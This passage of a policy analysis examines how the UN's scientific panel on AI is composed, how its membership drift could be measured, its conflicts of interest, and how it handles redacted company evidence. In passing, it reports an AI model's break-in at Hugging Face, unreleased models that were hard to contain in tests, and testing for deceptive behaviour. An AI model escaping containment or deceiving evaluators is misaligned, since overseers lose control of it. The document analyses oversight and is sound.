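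The IPCC's own counts show faster change since then. Women made up 21% of authors in the fifth cycle, 33% in the sixth and 46% in the seventh. The share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition, such as Russia, rose from 37% to 44% to 51% over the same cycles. The first two figures are higher than Mohite's 31% and 35%, probably because Mohite counts only developing countries.

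Participation is more uneven than the averages suggest. In 2011 Tiffany Ho-Lem, Hisham Zerriffi and Milind Kandlikar reported that 45% of countries had never supplied an IPCC author. In 2016 Esteve Corbera and colleagues traced where the people who wrote the fifth cycle's report on cutting emissions had trained and with whom they had published. American and British institutions had trained an unusually large share of them, including many from poorer countries. A small group regularly wrote papers together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists dominated, and there were hardly any humanities scholars. Corbera and colleagues concluded that adding countries may broaden the range of viewpoints less than people expect.

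The UN AI Panel shows a similar pattern. The UN General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* cover 37 nationalities. But eight members hold posts at American universities, and only two of them are American. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. These people may know their home countries very well, but a panel that wants to learn how a clinic in Burkina Faso uses AI should consider where candidates work as well as their nationality.

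Most of the panel's 40 members are computer scientists, but it also has a philosopher, a physician, a specialist in children's rights and a journalist. The biographies mention only one person with a career in economics, Leslie Teo, formerly chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and nobody who works on biosecurity. Employment and the misuse of biology are among the subjects on which the panel's July report reached no confident conclusions. Weak evidence is probably the main reason, but one economist also can't check the labour studies, debate them with another economist and draft the section. The panel is allowed to set up working groups and consult outsiders informally, and these two subjects would be a good place to start.

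### How long members serve

The ozone panel has kept its leaders for a long time and, in more than 30 years, has never replaced all its chairs at once. Robert Watson and Daniel Albritton co-chaired the first six editions, from 1989 to 2006. Ayité-Lô Ajavon of Togo joined them for the 2002 edition and stayed through 2014. Paul Newman of NASA and John Pyle of Cambridge became co-chairs for the 2010 edition and still held the post in 2022.

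This continuity probably helped keep the ozone reports comparable, since somebody in charge always remembered why the last edition had used a particular measure. It also creates a risk that the leaders' own views become entrenched in the text. The 2010 handover provides a weak test of that risk. Newman had led the NASA model that put Antarctic recovery at about 2068. As a co-chair, Newman evidently did not impose that estimate on the others, because the panel published earlier dates from a different kind of model.

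The IPCC limits its most senior leaders to one cycle in the same post, but they can move between posts. Jim Skea, for example, co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions during the sixth cycle before becoming chair of the whole panel for the seventh. Of the authors chosen for the sixth cycle, 53% were new to the IPCC. The panel also trains possible successors by having junior researchers, called chapter scientists, help authors with references and review comments. *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) includes a chapter by Karin Gustafsson on early-career researchers in the process.

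The argument for long terms is weaker for AI than for ozone. A chemist's knowledge of stratospheric chlorine stays useful for decades, while hands-on experience with AI models goes out of date in a year or two unless the person keeps working with new ones. Experience of running an assessment lasts longer, so a chair could reasonably serve for six years and the specialists on current systems for three.

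### Measuring composition drift

The studies of IPCC authorship count people but don't show whether a change of authors altered any finding. That question matters because the IPCC's thresholds for dangerous warming fell over a period in which about half the authors changed with each assessment. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raise the same question about the UN AI Panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They observe that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, they argue, readers can't tell whether the emphasis comes from the evidence or from who is on the panel.

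When a panel's membership changes, it can measure how much the change affects its ratings by asking the new members to rate the old evidence before they rate the new evidence. Members might, for example, rate the seriousness of a risk on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Old evidence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old panel | 4.0 | (not asked) |
| New panel | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The published rating rises from 4.0 to 5.0. On the same old evidence that its predecessor rated 4.0, the new panel gives a rating of 4.6, so 0.6 of the rise comes from the change in membership. The new panel then raises its rating to 5.0 when it sees the new evidence, so the other 0.4 comes from evidence. A government that had read only the two published ratings would have thought the new evidence raised the rating by 1.0, two and a half times its actual effect.

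This calculation assumes that the two panels would differ by the same amount on any evidence, which implies that the old panel would have rated the new evidence 4.4. If the old panel would have rated it 4.8 instead, the panels differ by only 0.2 on the new evidence, and 0.8 of the rise comes from evidence when measured by the old panel's ratings. Both calculations are legitimate, and averaging them gives 0.4 for membership and 0.6 for evidence. The departing members can fill in the empty cell by rating the new evidence themselves, which would take them a day or two with a good summary of the new studies.

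Hindsight is a harder problem. Someone who has read about the break-in at Hugging Face can't rate the evidence from 2025 as if the break-in had never happened. They will probably rate that evidence higher than they would have at the time, and the calculation will then attribute to membership a change that the break-in caused.

A simpler version avoids much of this. The panel writes perhaps eight two-page case files, some about invented AI systems, and keeps them unchanged for ten years. Every new member rates all eight on joining, before meeting the others, and every departing member rates them again on leaving. Rating the files takes each person an afternoon. If the newcomers average 4.6 on files that the people they replaced rated 4.0, the panel knows the direction and rough size of the drift. Nobody can look up what later happened to an invented system, although general news about AI will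 still affect people's answers. Comparing each departing member's two sets of ratings also shows whether that person changed their mind while serving, which is separate from drift.

The method measures what people think alone, but a panel writes its report after discussion, where a persuasive chair or a stubborn minority can change the result. Eight files also can't cover every subject. And if the organisers used the ratings to choose members, candidates would learn to give the expected answers. The panel should therefore collect ratings only after members are appointed, and publish averages without names.

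Panel averages will drift somewhat by chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the averages of two panels of 40 picked at random from the same pool of candidates will typically differ by about 0.2 points. A shift of 0.6 points, nearly three times that, would suggest that something about the selection had changed.

Drift isn't necessarily an error. If the old panel had no biosecurity specialists and the new one has four, the new rating of biological risk may be better. The panel should publish the size of the drift next to the rating so that readers can judge it, but should not adjust the rating to correct for it.

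### Replacing everyone at once or a third at a time

All 40 members of the UN AI Panel serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution does not mention renewal or staggering, so the General Assembly could reappoint all 40 members in 2029 or replace them all.

If none of the present members are reappointed, the new members would have to publish their first edition within months of meeting each other, as the present members did in 2026. They would also have to finish a draft that the departing members had begun, without anyone who understood the choices behind it.

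With staggered terms, about 13 members would leave each year. Successive editions would share about 27 members, editions two years apart about 13, and editions three years apart none. Members could also be allowed to serve a second term. If half of those finishing a first term did so, successive editions would share about 31 members, and editions three years apart would still share some. The table compares the arrangements as if each had applied from the start.

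| Arrangement | Shared with previous edition, 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Shared with the edition three years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms end together, no renewal | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| A third leave each year, no renewal | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Terms staggered, half renewed once | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 13 |

Over three years, the arrangements in the top two rows each bring in 40 new members, with an average overlap of 27 between successive editions. Staggering spreads out the replacements, so there are always members who can explain last year's decisions. If replacing every member would shift a rating by 0.6, staggering splits that shift into three steps of about 0.2.

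Those small steps are easier to mistake for a real change in risk. A careful reader would be suspicious of a sudden jump in 2029, right after 40 people had left, but three rises of 0.2 in a row look like a steadily growing risk. A panel with staggered terms therefore needs the test files more than one that changes all at once, and it should report the total drift over several years as well as the latest step.

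Renewal also affects independence. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy whoever decides on it. The EU has accepted this risk for its scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) says that members serve two-year renewable terms. The European Commission appointed all 60 of them in June 2026 and is also the authority they advise. A group of science academies could decide on renewals instead, or the UN could draw lots among the members who want to stay.

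The UN General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, 17 months before the current members' terms end. It could choose 26 members by lot, extend 13 of them by one year and 13 by two, and appoint 14 new members for a full term in 2029. The panel would then keep 26 experienced people for that year's report and replace about a third of its members each year after that. The two co-chairs, whose terms currently end on the same day, should be in different groups.

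### A sudden removal in 2014

Staggered terms work only if the organization running the panel keeps to them. Members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity were supposed to serve overlapping terms, but the NIH, which runs the board, kept extending the terms of people who had served since the board's first meeting in 2005. In July 2014, the NIH ended the terms of the 11 remaining founding members, who made up nearly half of the 23-member board.

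NIH said that rotation was normal, that it had already extended these terms several times, and that it wanted fresh perspectives and new expertise. Those reasons are sensible. Nine years is a long time to serve on an advisory board, and the same people had handled the board's most disputed decision. They first advised against publishing the full details of two influenza studies, then reversed their view of one and changed their view of the other.

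Critics, including some of those removed, objected mainly to the timing. The board had not met since 2012. In the weeks before the email, workers at a federal laboratory had learned of a possible exposure to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. Scientists were also arguing over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In October the government paused funding for some of that research and asked the board for advice. The people with the longest experience of the subject were no longer members when the board prepared its final recommendations, which it gave in May 2016.

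The critics were right about the timing, but the damage is easy to exaggerate. Twelve members stayed, so the board kept a larger share of its members than the UN AI Panel would keep in 2029 if nobody returned. The former members could still speak at public meetings, and several kept publishing on the subject. But the board lost an orderly handover. Had NIH replaced three founders a year from 2009, all would have left before the events of 2014, and nobody could have suspected a connection. Even in 2014, six months' notice would have let the old and new members work together once.

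The removal also made it harder to interpret the board's later advice. Anyone comparing its views on risky virus research before and after 2014 has to allow for both new evidence and a large change in membership. Nobody had asked the two groups to judge the same cases.

### Which interests exclude someone

The UN AI Panel relies on disclosure. Candidates had to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution excludes only UN employees outright. In the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres promised that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution".

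Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Based on the members' biographies, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Other members have ties to companies outside the United States or to smaller firms. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now runs a research laboratory.

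The public can't see what interests any of the panel's 40 members declared. Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues note that the July report contained no individual declarations, and compare this with the practice of three older bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of these models, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They do not doubt the members' integrity, and Virginia Dignum supported creating the panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

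The dispute also concerns the panel's donors. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Some links of this kind are on the public record. The panel thanks the Omidyar Network Fund for its support, alongside the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it and two other foundations had together bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares. LawZero, the nonprofit AI laboratory that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, has received money from Jaan Tallinn and from Schmidt Sciences, an organisation associated with Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Tallinn led Anthropic's first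 funding round in 2021, and Schmidt invested in it too, according to the *Timeline of Anthropic*.

These links are real but indirect. A gift to LawZero does not give Bengio a share in Anthropic's profits, and there is no evidence that any donor changed a sentence of the panel's report. Money from technology fortunes is also hard to avoid in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and Dignum's criticism, has taken grants from Omidyar Network. But a panel that relies on public trust can't wait for proof of influence before it addresses such links. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers study panels set up by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a report however competent its authors are. The UN panel could have addressed most of this concern in July by publishing the size and conditions of each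 donation and every member's declaration.

Experts can have non-financial interests in a panel's conclusions. A researcher who has argued for years that AI could escape human control has a reputation at stake, and so does one who has called the idea a distraction. The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face incident shows how such differences affect the framing of a report. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. They would have started from the company's poor security and its legal liability. A panel with more lawyers and security engineers might well have agreed with them. Conflict-of-interest forms would not have revealed this difference in outlook. Excluding everyone with a strong view would leave a panel of people who have thought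 little about the subject, so the remedy is to put people who disagree on the same drafting team.

The EU excludes AI company employees from its expert panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel's experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and their declarations of interest are public. The rule suits the panel's job, since its members can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert about a particular company's model, which may lead to new legal duties for the company. The EU panel also needs company insiders less than the UN panel does, because with the support of a third of its members it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The UN panel has no such power and depends more on what its members already know.

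The argument against excluding industry experts is that the panel would lose that knowledge. Much of what matters about the most capable systems, such as how developers train them and which safeguards failed in internal tests, never appears in journals. Researchers outside the companies may spend months studying a problem that the developers solved or abandoned last year. Exclusion would also reduce the panel's knowledge of some regions. Tadesse, for example, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and few members of any international panel have practical experience of applying AI in East Africa.

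However, the UN panel's present members don't give it much of this benefit. None of the 40 works at OpenAI or Anthropic, which make two of the three leading families of models. Barral works at Google DeepMind, which makes the third, but leads research there that includes healthcare. An employee is also bound by confidentiality and can't simply tell the panel what the company has found. So the panel has the appearance of a conflict of interest without having gained much inside information. It could get more from engineers who answer written questions with their employers' permission, or from people who have recently left these companies.

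A rule for AI assessments should let company staff give evidence and check drafts for mistakes, as they already do for the International AI Safety Report, but not decide an assessment's conclusions. The table lists suggested limits.

| Interest | What the person may do |
|---|---|
| Main job at a developer whose models the panel assesses, or shares in one | Give evidence and review drafts, but not serve as a member |
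| Grants, free computing power or paid advice from such a developer in the past three years | Serve, but not draft or decide findings about that company's systems |
| Main job at a company that uses AI but doesn't develop the models under assessment | Serve, but not draft findings about its products or its suppliers |
| A strong public position on a disputed question | Serve, with somebody of the opposite view on the same drafting team |

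Under this rule, Barral and Nickel would become witnesses or reviewers, and so would Tadesse, since Microsoft also develops general-purpose models. The UN would have to look for another expert on African applications, perhaps at a university in Nairobi or Kampala, and pay for that person's time. The rule would still let in most academics, including many who have received some industry money. A stricter rule that barred anyone with a past industry grant would shrink the pool so far that the panel might lose more in competence than it gained in trust.

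Somebody also has to apply the rule. Members are badly placed to judge colleagues they will work with for three years, and the UN office that raises money for the panel shouldn't judge the donors. An outside committee of three or four people, with experience of medical regulation for instance, could read the declarations, publish its decisions and order a member to withdraw from a topic. The resolution does not provide for such a committee, but the panel may write its own procedures, so it could invite one without waiting for the General Assembly.

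## Handling evidence that is secret, hazardous or held by companies

Keeping company staff off a panel stops them from deciding its conclusions, but their employers still hold much of the evidence. Climate panels rarely have this problem. IPCC authors mostly assess published studies, which anyone who doubts a finding can read. When they use an unpublished source, they have to keep a copy that reviewers can ask to see.

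The AI assessments also rely mainly on existing research, but most published research covers released models, and companies have stronger ones. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

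Testing each model just before release would also miss a lot. The behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to work inside the companies, but the example supports it.

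Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, reports that each company has found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. A panel modelled on climate assessments would have only the announcement to assess.

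### The two bird flu papers

Biologists faced the problem of dangerous results in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted one to *Nature*.

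The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while the government looked for a way to give the omitted details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

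In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva, including both lead scientists and many other flu specialists. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Two expert groups had thus reached opposite conclusions about much the same work within about two months.

When the biosecurity board met again at the end of March, it had revised manuscripts from both teams. Fouchier's new version made it clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, although many news reports had implied otherwise. The two scientists answered questions in person. Members also heard unpublished information about how the findings could help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and received a classified briefing on the risk of misuse.

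By then the plan for restricted sharing had failed, mainly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and a redacted version that would have withheld the details even from people who could use them to protect the public. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June.

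Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who had voted with the minority, wrote to the NIH in April, alleging that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. He also said the board had heard too little from experts with no stake in publication. NIH officials rejected the charge. But the NIH had helped pay for both studies and ran the board's office, so it was poorly placed to choose the evidence.

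The new information may well have justified the change of mind. But outsiders could not judge whether the selection of speakers was fair, because some of the evidence was unpublished or classified. Three changed votes would have produced a tie on Fouchier's paper, and nobody can say whether different speakers would have changed them.

A panel that uses restricted evidence should therefore keep a log and publish it with the report, even if the evidence itself stays secret. Each entry needs to record:

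- what the members saw, in which version, and on what date
- who supplied it, and who chose the speakers
- what the panel asked for and did not get
- what the panel left out of its report, at whose request and for what reason.

A panel should also arrange for restricted access before the need arises. The American officials had only a few months to devise a restricted-access scheme while two journals waited, and when they failed, the board lost restricted access as a middle option.

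### What AI developers now show to outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to show internal evidence to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working within the company. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It is instead giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

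A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than "employee-like access", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit sets out what it agreed to:

- For six weeks, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning.
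- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment.
- OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit for an assessment panel, because the public report will cover only models that outsiders can already study to some extent. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a record of this kind would have helped settle Osterholm's complaint.

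Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

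Even when evaluators have good access, their published report can leave out much of the evidence. METR's first big report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

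An earlier Anthropic report on the same subject shows how redaction can change the message. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with the company's estimate, but a government would reasonably have concluded from it that the factor was well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

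Governments have had trouble getting the missing evidence too. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused for the company a week later because the details could help other developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day that this reason for not publishing the report did not justify withholding it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If a national parliament has to negotiate for documents, a UN panel with no legal power to demand them will probably do no better.

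Developers can also withdraw access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In December a British minister told Parliament that the UK's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since testing is voluntary and a company can refuse it for one model and accept it for the next. But an assessment series would then lack results for some models, possibly those that would have had the worst results.

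### Four ways to use restricted evidence

A panel can limit itself to published evidence, accept confidential submissions, send a few cleared members to see secret material, or depend on evaluators who already work inside the companies.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence only | Every source and the reasoning from it | A developer leaves bad results unpublished, and the panel reports that it found no evidence of a problem |
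| Confidential submissions | Who submitted what kind of material, if the panel publishes a log | A developer sends only favourable results, or authors hide weak reasoning behind secrecy |
| Cleared subgroup that reports conclusions | The members' names and interests, their questions, the terms of access and any vote | Whoever grants the clearances excludes likely critics, or officials choose what the subgroup sees |
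| Embedded evaluators | The terms of access, the methods and the unredacted part of each report | A developer narrows the questions, redacts the important evidence or ends access after a critical report |

The best argument for using only published evidence is that the science is young. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has settled how to measure whether a system might try to escape human control, and researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on how to keep them. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so other researchers need to see their evidence and argue about it.

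But a strict rule against using unpublished evidence would reward secretive developers. A company that published worrying test results would see them in the next edition, while a rival with worse results could keep them out by not publishing. The rule would also leave governments without a judgement about internal models when they most need one.

Confidential submissions improve on this less than one might expect, because the developer chooses what to send. Suppose a company has ten studies of the same risk, all honestly conducted, whose results differ only through random error. If it submits the five most reassuring, their average will understate the risk by about 0.74 standard deviations. Five studies picked at random would typically miss by less than 0.5, in either direction. More studies don't solve the problem. If the company has a hundred and sends the most reassuring fifty, the random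 error almost disappears, but the bias rises slightly, to about 0.8. A panel should therefore ask for a list of all the company's studies on a question and choose which ones to read. If the company refuses, the panel should say so in its report.

A cleared subgroup works best when a competent person who sees the evidence can settle the question, as with the weaknesses in cryptography. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Other governments can act on that confirmation without knowing the method. Agreement among five cleared experts on how far AI speeds up research would be much less reassuring, since METR's own staff saw the same evidence and were not unanimous. For a question like that, the subgroup has to report its range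 of views and the kinds of evidence behind them.

Embedded evaluators can spend months inside a company, which members of an international panel with other jobs can't do. They are most useful to a series of assessments when they repeatedly ask several companies the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came close to this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An assessment panel could learn more about trends from five such rounds than from a series of pilots with different terms.

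A combination would probably work best. The panel would use published evidence wherever that is enough, and embedded evaluators' reports for questions about internal models and safeguards. A cleared subgroup of perhaps five members would read the unredacted reports and check whether the public versions represent them fairly. The panel should choose the subgroup itself and include at least one member who has publicly disagreed with the evaluators. Because the subgroup would read reports rather than run tests, its work might take a week or two for each edition. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 experts, and called for independent evaluation together with "transparent and tiered disclosure".

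The companies would have to agree to this access, and Anthropic's answer to Parliament suggests that they may not. Governments could make it a condition of selling models to public bodies. Until they do, the panel can publish a table in each edition showing what each large developer let it see. A developer that showed the panel nothing would have to explain why it refused access that its competitors gave.

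### A rule for sources without peer review

Most evidence about current AI systems has not been through peer review, whether it is secret or not. The UK government's rules for the AI Safety Report already allow high-quality sources of this kind, but "high-quality" is hard to apply consistently when the authors change. A stricter rule could have four parts:

1. The source names its authors and funders, and any interest they have in the result.
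2. It describes the methods and data well enough for a specialist to find a serious mistake. If the details are restricted, a member of the cleared subgroup reads them.
3. Two specialists without ties to the source review it for the panel, and the panel publishes their comments with any restricted details removed.
4. The panel keeps a dated copy, because companies revise web pages and remove old reports.

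A source that fails any part can still show that somebody made a claim, but it can't support a main finding. For example, a company's announcement that its model is safe would count only as evidence of the company's position until an independent specialist had checked the tests. Announcements that harm the company's interests deserve somewhat more weight, though a warning about a powerful new model can also serve as advertising.

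The third part of the rule would catch real errors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The sample was also too small to provide much evidence. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and other, newer evidence, but it judged the company's evidence inadequate. A panel that recorded only METR's agreement would have missed the problem with the company's argument.

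### How to word a restricted finding

Readers need to know which findings they can't check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a useful precedent, because it lists the non-public material the reviewers saw and tries to mark each conclusion that relies on it. An assessment panel could attach a standard note to every such finding:

> We have [level] confidence in this finding. On published evidence alone, our confidence would be [level]. [Number] members saw restricted evidence from [supplier] in [month]. They asked for [material] and did not receive it. We have left out [kind of detail] because [reason], and will review this decision in [year].

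The second sentence matters most because it lets readers see how much the secret evidence changed the judgement. If confidence rises from low to high because of documents that only five people have read, a government may want its own experts to see them before it passes a law. If the restricted evidence doesn't change the level of confidence, the panel should leave it out and avoid a dispute over it.

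The date for releasing or reviewing withheld evidence should depend on why it is secret. Details that could help a competitor in 2026 will probably have little commercial value by 2031, so the panel could ask companies to deposit them with a national archive for release after five years. A security flaw can become public once the people at risk have replaced the vulnerable software. Instructions that would help make a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades, so the panel should set a date to review them again without promising to release them.

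Each edition should also report what share of its main findings carry the note. If that share rises from one in ten to four in ten, outsiders can check much less of the assessment, even if the panel has become better informed.

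## Revising earlier conclusions without anchoring on them

A panel usually begins a new edition by reading the last report and asking what has changed since. This saves a lot of work and is usually sensible, because the earlier panel had reasons for its conclusions. But it also means that everyone sees the old figure first, and people who have seen a number tend to stay too close to it.

### Anchoring in the laboratory and among experts

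Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of volunteers and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the UN was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

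Psychologists measure anchoring by dividing the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between the two anchors. Here that is 20 divided by 55, or 36%. A score of 0% would mean the anchor had no influence, and a score of 100% would mean people adopted it as their answer.

Expertise gives little protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a house in Arizona and told different agents different asking prices. The agents' valuations shifted by 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students, and most of the agents denied that the asking price had affected them. In 2006 Birte Englich and colleagues asked German legal professionals to sentence a hypothetical shoplifter after rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to show a total of 3 or 9. Those who rolled a 9 gave an average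 sentence of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a 3.

The dice carried no information about the crime, but an asking price does say something about a house, and an earlier assessment says a lot about a risk. Statisticians would give it weight. If the old estimate has variance V₁, and independent new evidence has variance V₂, the best combined estimate moves from the old figure towards the new one by this share of the distance:

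V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

If the new evidence is as precise as all the earlier evidence combined, the panel should move its estimate halfway to the new figure. If the new evidence has one and a half times the variance, the panel should move 40% of the way. Anchoring means moving less than the evidence warrants, so a panel that stays near its old figure hasn't necessarily anchored.

In 2009, Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe described a case that can fairly safely be called anchoring. Economists forecasting monthly US statistics kept their forecasts too close to the previous few months' figures, so consistently that the direction of their errors was partly predictable. Bond traders seemed to allow for this, since prices reacted mainly to the unpredictable part of the error.

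### What a series of reports adds

An author who revises the previous assessment's chapter starts with text that reviewers have already corrected, and will naturally edit it sentence by sentence. The revised chapter then covers the same questions the old one was organized around. When a new study contradicts a paragraph, the author adds a sentence about the study next to it, when perhaps they should have replaced the paragraph.

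The burden of proof also falls only on people who want to change a figure. They have to defend the change to co-authors and reviewers, and at the IPCC also to governments, which have already accepted the old wording. So when the evidence supports two figures about equally well, assessors will nearly always keep the old one.

Panels also fear looking inconsistent, with some reason, because opponents of regulation can present any large revision as proof that the experts never knew what they were talking about.

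Anchoring can also come from outside the panel. In *Boundary Objects*, Bård Lahn describes how the IPCC published a method in 1990 for converting other greenhouse gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. The result depends heavily on the number of years considered, so the IPCC gave three versions "as candidates for discussion". Negotiators quickly adopted the method as a fact about the climate, and carbon markets came to set prices by it. Once contracts depend on a provisional number, revising it costs somebody money. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and that threshold could become hard to revise in the same way.

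### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

Climate sensitivity is the longest-running test of whether a series of assessments can revise its earlier conclusions. It is the amount of warming if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles and the climate then settles. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, explains that simple physics gives a little over 1°C. The rest depends on feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and a world with less ice reflects less sunlight. The most uncertain feedback is the effect of clouds.

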